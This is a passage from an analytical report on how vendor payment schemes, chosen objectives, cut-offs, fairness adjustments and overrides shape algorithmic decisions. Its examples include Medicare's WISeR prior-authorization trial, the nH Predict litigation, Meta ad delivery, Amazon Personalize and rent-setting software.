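A buyer can also create an objective by accident, through the way it pays the vendor. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, is testing an arrangement that carries this risk. Traditional Medicare has seldom required doctors to get approval before it will cover a treatment, a requirement known as prior authorization. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It covers more than a dozen services, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

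Six companies, mostly technology firms, review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI. CMS expected the technology to speed up decisions. According to the Federal Register's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), some private Medicare plans had reported almost instant approvals for services with very clear criteria. Doctors who do not ask for approval have their claims reviewed after treatment but before payment.

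The companies are supposed to apply Medicare's existing coverage rules, so their stated task is to decide whether each request meets those rules. Their pay depends on something else. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the payment for a refused request at

*B* × (1 − *d*) × 0.25 × *q*

Here *B* is Medicare's average spending on the service in that area. The discount *d* removes savings that Medicare was already making. It is the share of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier *q* is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's score on measures such as accuracy and speed.

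If *B* is $2,000 and *d* is 10%, a refusal earns $450 with the best quality score and $405 with the worst. An approval earns nothing. A company with the worst score could make up the loss by increasing the number of refusals that stand by a little over 11%.

A company can influence the number of refusals without training a model to refuse requests. It can do so through the cut-off it chooses, the versions it keeps, and the help it gives doctors with incomplete forms. If it makes those decisions based on revenue, the whole service will lean towards refusal even if the model's target is "meets Medicare's criteria".

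### The safeguards in WISeR

CMS anticipated the problem. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards:

- A licensed clinician must review every refusal.
- Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and can discuss it with a clinician.
- A company gets only one payment for each patient and service, however many times the doctor resubmits the request.
- The company loses its payment if the doctor or patient wins an appeal.
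- CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment from a company or remove it from the trial.

CMS argues that the single payment encourages companies to decide correctly the first time, because they bear the cost of handling every resubmission. Doctors can also earn an exemption from review if they make at least ten requests in an assessment period and have an approval rate of 90%. A company may lower that threshold but not raise it.

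Most of the financial safeguards depend on someone challenging the refusal. If doctors contest 60% of wrong refusals and win every time, the company still keeps its payment for the other 40%. Appeals are also difficult to use, because a doctor can formally appeal only after providing the treatment, without knowing whether Medicare will pay, and having the claim denied. Under the CMS guide, the company also loses its payment for a refusal if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and gets approval. A later request counts as new, so its approval does not cancel the payment for the earlier refusal.

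The clinicians and audits matter more because they can catch mistakes that nobody contests. How well they do this depends on how independently the clinicians work and whether auditors review enough uncontested refusals.

CMS had another way to pay. Hanson points out in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews. They gain nothing by refusing a claim, but they also have less reason to look hard for waste. A buyer that wants reviewers to look for waste without gaining from refusals could pay a fixed fee for each review and add a bonus for accuracy, measured by independent checks of both approvals and refusals.

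### First results and disputes

The first study of the trial, published in *JAMA* in October 2026, found that doctors provided fewer of the targeted services. Researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country from two years before the trial through its first six months. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to the other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no decline, so the review requirement probably caused the change.

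The effect on injections fell from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the effect on other services fell from 21% to 18%. Doctors may have learned how to meet the requirements, or the new process may have become smoother. The study could not show whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. That is the main question, because a company that refused requests at random would also reduce the use of services. Independent clinicians could help answer it by reviewing a random sample of refusals, but this would miss treatments that doctors never requested because of the paperwork.

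The launch went badly in several states. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for CMS's records and obtained about 1,000 pages. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) wrote for EFF that the records showed widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. A later release contained letters from CMS to four of the six companies. Hanson reports that 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company, Genzeon, had agreed to make initial decisions within three days. In Washington, CMS questioned Virtix Health's pattern of refusals. In Ohio, Innovaccer's website for requests had missed its extended deadline, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

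Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, the company in Arizona, blamed a rushed start and said its technical problems had not affected clinical decisions. The letters show that CMS was watching the companies closely, but Hanson notes that they do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. The clearest evidence of delay comes from a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State. Procedures that had taken about two weeks to complete now took four to eight weeks just to be approved. Hospital associations have an interest in the outcome. Delay is not the same as refusal, but it can still harm a patient in pain.

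*Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous"; federal officials said that prior authorization helps to reduce fraud and contain costs. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that CMS should have sent Congress the notice launching the trial before the notice took effect. The office concluded that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, which is close to what Mulligan and Bamberger had warned of.

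Congress has not stopped the trial. In July the Senate voted along party lines against an attempt to end it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A committee of the Republican-led House had approved a ban on funding the trial, but that bill stalled. The temporary law that now funds the government expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents could try to add a ban to the next funding law.

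### Clauses worth asking for

A contract can specify what a small buyer is getting and let the buyer leave if that changes, but it can't give the buyer control over a shared model.

| Clause | What the vendor agrees to do |
|---|---|
| Stated target | Attach the exact rule that turns past cases into positive and negative examples, the prediction period, and the measure used to approve new versions |
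| Notice of changes | Give warning before changing the target, the training data or a supplier's model, and keep the old version running while the buyer tests the new one |
| Test access | Score a sample of the buyer's past cases before the contract becomes binding and after each major update, and let the buyer compare results between groups |
| Local retraining | Adjust the model to the buyer's records where there are enough of them, and test the adjusted version |
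| Neutral payment | Charge fees that do not rise when the system refuses, flags or approves more people |
| Exit | Let the buyer leave without penalty after an unacceptable change, and return its data, past scores and decision logs in a usable form |

The stated target should come first, because it requires little of the vendor and the other clauses depend on it. If a contract promises only a "candidate quality score", the vendor can switch from predicting hires to predicting offers without breaching it, unless the rule that defines the score is attached.

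Test access lets a buyer try a product before signing, which the cities complained they could not do. A vendor that will not release its model can run the model on the buyer's sample itself, or agree to a short paid pilot. The buyer should choose the cases and withhold the outcomes until the vendor has returned the scores.

The right to retrain the model on local data is the hardest of these to obtain, for the reasons vendors give, and a buyer with few records may not benefit from it. It is more realistic for large organizations, such as the health systems that adjusted Epic's second sepsis model. A buyer that obtains this right should also settle who tests the adjusted model and who is responsible if it fails.

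An exit clause strengthens the other clauses only if leaving is practical. A city that has built its daily work around one product will hesitate to leave. Buyers can make leaving easier by keeping their own copies of scores and outcomes from the start, and by avoiding long contracts for systems they have not yet tested.

Buyers don't have to write all this themselves. The GovAI Coalition publishes a standard addendum in which vendors agree to plan for incidents, correct them, and give governments a way to monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the parts they considered most important. Governments that piggyback on another government's contract take over its terms, so a good first contract can benefit them too. No contract clause will help when an employee starts using a free tool on their own. To cover such tools, three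 of the cities had set up an AI review outside the normal purchasing process.

### What federal purchasing rules require

The US government has more bargaining power than a city, and its purchasing rules include several of these protections. In Memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, the White House budget office tells federal agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor by securing terms on data portability, the transfer of knowledge and clear pricing. Vendors may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial AI systems without the agency's explicit consent. The memo also calls for contracts that let agencies test and monitor systems over time and require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features.

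In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, proposed a standard clause for AI. The clause would make the company that signs a contract responsible for the conduct of its AI suppliers. Industry groups objected that many of these companies are resellers, which cannot bind the developers of the models they sell.

The objection is right that a small reseller can't force a large developer to change its terms, and if the clause were strict enough, some resellers might leave the market. But without such a clause, the risk falls on the agency, which may have no contract with the developer. One compromise would be to make resellers list the promises they can't get from the developer, so the agency can negotiate with the developer directly or choose another product.

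### Who answers in law

The European Union's AI Act divides legal duties between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer, usually the buyer. Its most detailed rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and credit. For these systems, the provider must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, test the system and write technical documentation. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.

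The Act requires the technical documentation to cover what the system is "designed to optimise for", which buyers have great trouble finding out. However, the provider prepares this documentation for regulators. Deployers are entitled to instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, but these may not include the exact target. A European buyer can ask for a contract term that requires the vendor to share the relevant passage of the documentation. This should take the vendor little extra effort, since it has to write the passage anyway.

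A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, such as using a general chatbot to rank job applicants. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose. Retraining a model on a new target could easily qualify, so a buyer that wants local retraining should ask the provider to include it in that assessment.

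The Act, as passed in 2024, set most high-risk rules to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Buyers should confirm which date applies to their system. A contract can require the vendor to meet the same standards earlier.

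American law has no equivalent division of duties, so courts are applying older laws to vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that employers rejected him for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software, which he says discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday argues that it only supplies software and that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. On the facts Mobley alleged, the software took part in deciding whom to reject, rather than just applying the employers' criteria. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim.

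Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but the reasoning suggests that a vendor is more exposed to liability if its product selects people by the vendor's own criteria than if it only carries out the customer's instructions. Either way, employers remain responsible for their own hiring decisions, even if the vendor promises to cover their losses.

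## What a buyer can still adjust: lists of objectives, cut-offs and overrides

After signing the contract, a buyer can usually change some settings without asking the vendor. The most powerful setting is the choice of objective, because it changes what the system learns or how it ranks its options. A cut-off changes only what the buyer does with the scores, and an override changes one decision at a time.

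### Picking an objective from a list

Amazon Personalize recommends products, films or articles to a client's customers. Unlike most vendors of risk scores, Amazon trains a separate model for each client, on records of how that client's customers behaved. Because the client pays for the training, Amazon loses little by offering a choice of objectives.

Buyers still have a narrow choice of objectives. In the recommendation service sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, the primary objective is relevance, which means predicting the items a person will most likely interact with, for example by clicking (AWS, *Optimizing a solution for an additional objective*). Since August 2021, clients have been able to add a second objective, such as revenue or profit margin (AWS, *Optimize personalized recommendations for the business metric of your choice*, 2021). They select one numeric column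 in their catalogue and set the emphasis to off, low, medium or high, where medium weights relevance and the added objective equally. The service then favours items with higher numbers in that column.

The column is often a proxy for what the buyer wants. A streaming company that wants people to watch longer can select the length of each video, but a viewer may abandon a three-hour film after ten minutes. A shop that wants more revenue can select price, although AWS warns that recommending only expensive items may put customers off.

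Suppose, for example, that a shop gives equal weight to the chance of a sale and the price. It divides the price by 400 so that both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Item | Price | Chance of a sale if shown | Expected revenue | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | $10 | 90% | $9 | 0.46 |
| Boxed set | $40 | 60% | $24 | 0.35 |
| Camera | $400 | 5% | $20 | 0.53 |

The boxed set would bring in the most money, but the camera comes first. If the shop ignores price, the novel comes first. No pair of weights puts the boxed set at the top, because expected revenue is the chance of a sale multiplied by the price, and a weighted sum of the two can't reproduce that. Amazon may combine them in a better way. A client can check by trying different settings on similar groups of customers and comparing the sales.

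Sales are a better test than the measure Personalize supplies, which can be high even if nobody buys anything. For revenue, Personalize takes the total price of the items each user clicked among their 25 most expensive recommendations and divides it by the total price of all the recommended items the user clicked. A user who clicked a $100 item among those 25 and a $20 item outside them would get 100/120, or 0.83. One who clicked only a $10 item among the 25 would get 1. Personalize then averages and rescales these figures.

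AWS's *Optimizing a solution with events configuration* describes a different control, available in newer versions of the service's two main model types. A client can give some recorded events more weight than others, such as purchases over clicks. This is closer to choosing the target itself. Buyers of language models can make some comparable choices through written instructions and fine-tuning.

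### Advertising goals and the audience a platform finds

Advertising platforms also let buyers choose an objective. The list that Meta introduced for Facebook and Instagram in 2022 has six: awareness, traffic, engagement, leads, app promotion and sales. The choice affects which action Meta tries to predict for each user. When several advertisers compete to reach the same person, Meta ranks their advertisements by

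bid × predicted chance of the action + quality

The advertiser chooses which action to optimize for, such as clicks, and can limit its bid. Meta predicts how likely each person is to take that action and judges the ad's quality, while rival bids affect the price. An employer can therefore ask for clicks from all adults in a state and still reach a very uneven audience.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, demonstrated this by buying real advertisements on Facebook. They gave job advertisements identical targeting and changed only the job. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% White for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Facebook reported users' region but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records to build audiences with White voters from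 some regions and Black voters from others, then inferred race from region.

The researchers tested whether the audiences were skewed only because men and women reacted differently to the pictures and the platform followed their clicks. They made some pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. The audiences remained skewed, which suggests that Facebook was predicting who would be interested from the content of the picture.

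Ali and colleagues also found that audiences contained a larger share of men when daily budgets were smaller. Differences in price could produce this effect. Suppose a thousand views cost $5 for men and $8 for women because more advertisers are competing for women's attention, and both groups click equally often. A platform that tries to get the most clicks for the money will show the advertisement to men until the cheaper views run out, so a small budget may reach hardly any women.

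In June 2022 Meta settled a housing discrimination case with the US Justice Department and agreed to build what it calls a variance reduction system. While a housing advertisement is running, the system compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen it with those of the people eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference. Meta launched the system in January 2023 and later extended it to advertisements for jobs and credit.

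Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside in 2025 and found that it reduced the differences between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. They also criticized the settlement for counting views instead of individuals, because a platform can meet such a standard by showing the same advertisement repeatedly to the same few people. The settlement did not cover education. In an audit published in 2024, Imana and two colleagues had found that Meta showed advertisements for for-profit colleges to a higher proportion of Black users than similar advertisements for public colleges.

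Advertisers cannot correct such a skew by choosing broader targeting, because the skew arises after that choice. They can optimize for reach rather than clicks, or run separate campaigns with their own budgets in different places. For housing, jobs and credit ads, Meta restricts targeting by age and gender to prevent discrimination, so advertisers have fewer ways to balance the audience themselves.

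### Choosing a cut-off

Most buyers of risk scores have no list of objectives to adjust, and their main control is the cut-off, which sets the balance between missing people who should be flagged and flagging people who shouldn't be. When a college adviser works from a list of flagged students, the adviser may never learn that a student left off the list is struggling. A student who is flagged but doing well takes up a meeting that someone else needed and may conclude that the college expects them to fail.

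When a flag counts as the positive result, a missed student is a false negative and a needless flag is a false positive. McConvey and colleagues reverse these names in their study of early-warning systems because they treat a prediction of success as the positive result.

If a score is well calibrated, the college can choose a cut-off by deciding how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be a student's risk of struggling, *m* the harm of missing a struggling student and *c* the harm of a needless flag. Flagging the student is better when *pm* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means when

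*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

If missing a student is four times as bad as a needless flag, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. This assumes that a meeting with an adviser helps. If more students are above the cut-off than the advisers can see, the college has to raise it or hire more advisers. The formula also requires a probability, so it would not work with the GRAD score's 50–150 scale unless the district first compared scores with outcomes in its own records.

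A cut-off can't change the order of the scores, so a hospital could not have removed the racial bias from the cost-based health score by lowering the cut-off.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

A college may find that its score misses struggling students more often in one group than in another. It might ask the vendor for a score that is calibrated in both groups and whose false positive and false negative rates don't differ between them. If the groups struggle at different rates, no such score exists unless its predictions are perfect.

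Suppose two groups have 1,000 students each, and every student has a risk score of either 60% or 10%. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and the college flags every student with a score of 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who struggle | 400 | 200 |
| Students flagged | 600 | 200 |
| Flagged students who struggle | 360 | 120 |
| Struggling students missed | 40 (10%) | 80 (40%) |
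| Other students flagged needlessly | 240 (40%) | 80 (10%) |

In either group, a flagged student has a 60% chance of struggling, so an adviser can interpret a flag the same way for everyone. But the college misses 40% of the struggling students in group B and only 10% of those in group A. To miss only 10% in group B, it would have to find 60 more struggling students among those with low scores. Only one in ten low-scoring students struggles, so it would have to flag about 600 more people. The share of students in group B who are flagged but not struggling, out of all those not struggling, would then rise from 10% to about 78%.

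The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let *p* now be the share of a group that struggles, *s*₁ the average score of the students who struggle, and *s*₀ the average score of those who do not. If the score is calibrated, its average over the whole group equals *p*, so

*p* = *s*₀ + *p*(*s*₁ − *s*₀)

Suppose two groups have the same *s*₁ and the same *s*₀ but different values of *p*. The right-hand side is a straight line in *p*, and it can equal *p* at two different points only if *s*₀ is 0 and *s*₁ is 1, which means that every student who struggles has a score of 100% and every other student zero. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published this result in 2016. In 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova published a similar one for yes-or-no flags. If the groups have different rates of the outcome, but flagged people in both are equally likely to have it, the groups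 can't have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate unless the flags are perfect.

A better model can reduce the conflict, but the buyer still has to choose what to equalize. A college whose advisers use scores to judge how urgently each student needs help has good reason to want a given score to mean the same thing in every group. If students can get help only by being flagged, the share of struggling students who are not flagged may matter more.

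### Adjusting the outputs of a closed model

Researchers have proposed many post-hoc adjustments for buyers who want to reduce differences between groups but can't change the model. McConvey and colleagues tested six of them on 168,550 records of first-semester students at a public college in Ontario. The target was whether a student finished the programme within the time allowed. Students who transferred to another college counted as unsuccessful, along with those who failed or ran out of money.

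The researchers could not experiment on the college's working system, so they trained a model of the same general type, with 46 inputs that the college would have at enrolment. They treated it as if a vendor had locked it, so none of the six methods could examine or retrain it. Five used only the model's scores, the students' groups and, in some cases, past outcomes. The sixth also used the college's own student data. They set up the methods on one part of the data and tested them on a separate set of 42,138 records.

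The table shows the results of three of the methods when the aim was to treat domestic and international students more equally. "Missed" means the share of eventually unsuccessful students the model did not flag.

| | Domestic flagged | International flagged | Domestic missed | International missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Reject option | 28.7% | 7.9% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
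| Bias mitigation | 24.4% | 4.4% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| Equal flag rates | 53.0% | 56.4% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

The "reject option" method changes predictions for students near the cut-off in favour of a disadvantaged group. "Bias mitigation" estimates how a student's prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and corrects the predictions that seem most affected. Both methods require identifying the disadvantaged group. The researchers' versions treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. This was international students, although the model already predicted success for them more often. Both methods therefore widened the gap they were supposed to close. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all of them for international students.

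McConvey and colleagues call international students the already advantaged group because the model rated them more favourably. But a favourable prediction doesn't help a struggling student, because no adviser will get in touch. A college can't tell from the scores whether to regard a flag as an offer of help or as a stigma. If it regards flags as help, it would want to flag more international students, and if it regards them as a stigma, it would want to flag fewer domestic students.

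The researchers then repeated the test, treating the group with the lower rate of predicted success as disadvantaged. The reject option narrowed the gap in flag rates from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points, but it now missed 49.9% of the unsuccessful domestic students. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because the researchers' version could correct predictions only for a minority. The researchers wrote these versions themselves, so the result is better evidence that a careless default is dangerous than that the published methods are flawed. A buyer would have trouble noticing such a default in a vendor's "fairness" setting.

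The method that equalized flag rates set a separate cut-off for each group so that about half of the group's students would be flagged. This flagged many more of the students who were later unsuccessful, but also half of the international students who succeeded. The researchers estimate that colleges can offer early help to between 8% and 25% of students. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, flagging half the students would give each adviser about 100 to contact in the first weeks of term.

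However, the researchers chose the 50% target. A college could use the same method to flag 20% of each group, which its advisers might be able to handle. It would then miss more struggling students than if it flagged half, and it would still have to justify equal flag rates for groups that finish at different rates. The result shows that the 50% target was impractical, but it doesn't rule out equal flag rates in general.

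Another method limited the differences between gender groups in how often the model needlessly flagged successful students. It did so by removing most of the flags. The model then missed 83.7% of unsuccessful women, up from 56.1%, and 73.4% of unsuccessful men, up from 40.6%. A dashboard that reported only needless flags would have shown an improvement. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", in which the reported measures improve while students' situation stays the same or gets worse.

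The remaining two methods changed few predictions. None of the six methods reliably helped students whose gender was recorded as unknown, a category that combined non-binary students with people who had not answered. Before any adjustment, the model needlessly flagged a third of the successful students in this group, compared with about 3% of successful women and 7% of successful men. The test data included only 42 students in the group, so the estimate is rough, and a method that needs many examples from each group has few to use.

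These results come from one college and a research model. The researchers could not check whether the model's predictions resembled those of the college's real system. They also had no records of which students had already received help, or of students' race or disability. The percentages may be very different elsewhere. More generally, a buyer should count the missed students and needless flags in each group, before and after any adjustment, and compare the length of the list with the staff available.

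### Overrides and the staff targets that can cancel them

An override lets a person reject what a system recommends. It can correct any mistake, but only if staff notice the mistake and feel free to act on it. Doctors who could override the cost-based health score corrected little of its bias. Employers can also discourage overrides through the way they judge their staff, which is an issue with rent-setting software too.

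A Minnesota lawsuit involving nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, concerns this problem. NaviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital, and its clients are insurers that offer Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. UnitedHealth became a client in July 2019, and one of its subsidiaries bought naviHealth in May 2020, so UnitedHealth has been both buyer and owner. NaviHealth still serves other insurers. It took the name Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

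nH Predict estimates, among other things, how many days a patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. The tool compares each new patient with past ones. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that its database covers about six million patients. Past stays are a questionable guide to need because they also reflect what insurers were willing to pay for.

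The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they also say that members overpaid for their insurance because the company did not provide the claims review it had promised.

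UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool makes coverage decisions. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. If they can't tell whether care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors, who the company says apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the tool. The company describes the tool as a planning aid, used for example to arrange equipment before a patient goes home.

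The same document acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review a patient's stay. At each review, the coordinator either extends coverage or refers the case to a doctor. A tool can therefore influence denials even if a doctor makes every one, because an earlier review gives the insurer an earlier chance to stop paying. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgement.

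How freely they can use that judgement depends partly on how the company evaluates them. According to Potter, citing reporting by the news site STAT, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. No court has ruled on these claims.

Such a target would leave little room for overrides. Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients, each with a projected stay of 20 days, and the employer measures the total. The projected total is 1,000 days, so the coordinator can exceed it by ten. If one patient needs 15 extra days, someone else would have to leave earlier than projected. The coordinator could still override any single projection but could not exceed the projected average by much, even if the tool underestimated what most patients needed. An employer that wants to control costs without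 this effect could review a random sample of long and short stays to see whether each was justified.

### What the litigation has established

Public discussion of nH Predict often cites a "90% error rate". Potter explains that the figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That would be two appeals out of 1,000 denials, which is very weak evidence about the other 998. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and others may be too ill to try. Reversals are also common across private Medicare plans. In 2023, patients appealed about 12% of prior authorization refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

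The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites an October 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee. The report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests that the tool may have contributed, but naviHealth's staff and its tool arrived together, so we can't tell from the increase how much the tool contributed.

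The court has not decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. In February 2025 it dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, depend on plan documents in which UnitedHealth told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. An organization that makes such a promise may later have to show how much its staff really decided.

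In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over many internal documents, including records of the tool's development goals and of its review by the company's AI board. She also ordered it to produce evaluation and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors who make care recommendations. She refused the plaintiffs' request for the tool's data, rules and source code, which she did not consider relevant to the contract claims. In this dispute, evidence of how managers treated the tool's users may be more useful than the tool's code.

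On 1 September 2026 the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The company wanted to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which can block damages claims over prices filed with a regulator. In May the court had given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other members as a class, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may have changed, because in September the court extended one deadline and told both sides to propose changes to others. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit in Kentucky, filed in December 2023 according to Georgetown Law.

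## Software that sets prices for profit

Landlords, petrol stations and hotels buy software that recommends their prices or sets them directly. Its objective is usually revenue or profit, like that of the lender who wanted to maximize expected profit, and few businesses would object to that. But vendors often sell the same product to competing businesses. If the software maximizes the group's combined profit instead of each business's own, customers pay more.

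### From a demand estimate to a rent

The software uses past records to estimate demand, meaning how many customers would buy at each price. It then calculates the price with the highest expected revenue or profit. Suppose a landlord has one empty flat, and the software estimates a 90% chance of letting it this month at $1,500, 80% at $1,700 and 60% at $2,000. The expected rents are $1,350, $1,360 and $1,200, so the software recommends $1,700, even though the flat is more likely to stay empty at that price than at $1,500.

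RealPage sells the best-known rent-setting software in the United States, including YieldStar and a newer product, AI Revenue Management. According to the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), one model in the newer product predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply for a flat, and two others predict whether a current tenant will renew, one before the landlord approves a renewal offer and one afterwards. RealPage keeps the full calculation secret. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, quote a company document that describes using anonymized rents from many sources to estimate the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%.

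A recommendation affects tenants only if the landlord adopts it. YieldStar's dashboard gave managers two choices, "Accept Rates" and "Review Rates". RealPage says landlords are free to change or ignore its recommendations, but managers reportedly accept 80–90% of them. An "auto accept" setting can apply recommendations within preset limits without a manager's review. A high acceptance rate may mean that the prices are good, or only that accepting them takes less effort.

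### Two landlords with the same demand data

Suppose two landlords have no costs, and each lets this many units:

100 − 2 × its own rent + its rival's rent

If one landlord raises its rent by 1, it loses two tenants. One moves to the rival and the other leaves the market.

The two landlords charge rents *p*₁ and *p*₂. The first landlord's profit is *p*₁(100 − 2*p*₁ + *p*₂), which is highest where 100 − 4*p*₁ + *p*₂ = 0. The second landlord faces the same problem, so both charge 100/3, or 33.3. If the software maximizes their joint profit instead, it sets the same rent *p* for both. Each lets 100 − *p* units, and the total profit, 2*p*(100 − *p*), is highest when *p* is 50.

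| The software maximizes | Rent | Units each lets | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each landlord's own profit | 33.3 | 66.7 | 2,222 |
| Their joint profit | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

Both rows use the same demand data, but the joint calculation produces a higher rent because a tenant who moves to the rival still pays rent to a member of the group. If the software gave the rival's profit half the weight of the landlord's own, the rent would be 40.

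In real markets, the difference depends on which elasticity the software uses. *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, takes estimates from an earlier draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper: −4.79 for a single building and −1.93 for the whole market. Under a standard formula, a profit-maximizing seller's markup, as a share of the price, is 1 divided by the elasticity, ignoring the minus sign. The markup would be about 21% of the rent for a building acting alone and 52% if every building acted as one. The second figure is an extreme case, because no vendor has every building as a customer, and elasticity changes as rents rise. Calder-Wang and Kim say it is unclear whether RealPage's calculation uses the elasticity facing one landlord or the one facing all its customers together.

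Software that maximizes only one landlord's profit can also arrive at the joint price if its data are poor. Suppose the two landlords have always changed their rents together. In their records, each landlord loses one tenant when rents rise by 1, because neither gains tenants from the other. Software that ignores the rival's rent will therefore estimate demand as 100 − *p* and choose 50.

A landlord can test for this problem by charging slightly less than the software recommends in some of its buildings. In the example, a landlord that cuts its rent from 50 to 45 while its rival stays at 50 lets 60 units and earns 2,700, up from 2,500. If both start at 33.3, a landlord that cuts its rent to 30 sees its profit fall from 2,222 to 2,200. If lower rents earn the landlord more, the software isn't maximizing that landlord's profit. The cause could be a joint objective or a bad estimate of demand,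 and either would be a good reason to question the vendor.

### When a shared vendor would add a markup

*The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) shows why a vendor might not prefer the joint price, even though richer customers can pay higher fees. A seller decides how much to pay for software based on how much more it earns with the software than without it. If the software raises the prices of everyone who uses it, a seller without it can undercut them all, which reduces what that seller would pay for it.

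In their model, many sellers each face a demand of *a* − *bp* + *dP*, where *p* is the seller's own price and *P* is the average price of its rivals. The landlord example has the same form, with *a* = 100, *b* = 2 and *d* = 1. Demand differs between local markets, and only the vendor can tell where it is strong. The vendor charges a flat fee, and sellers decide whether to subscribe and whether to follow the recommended prices.

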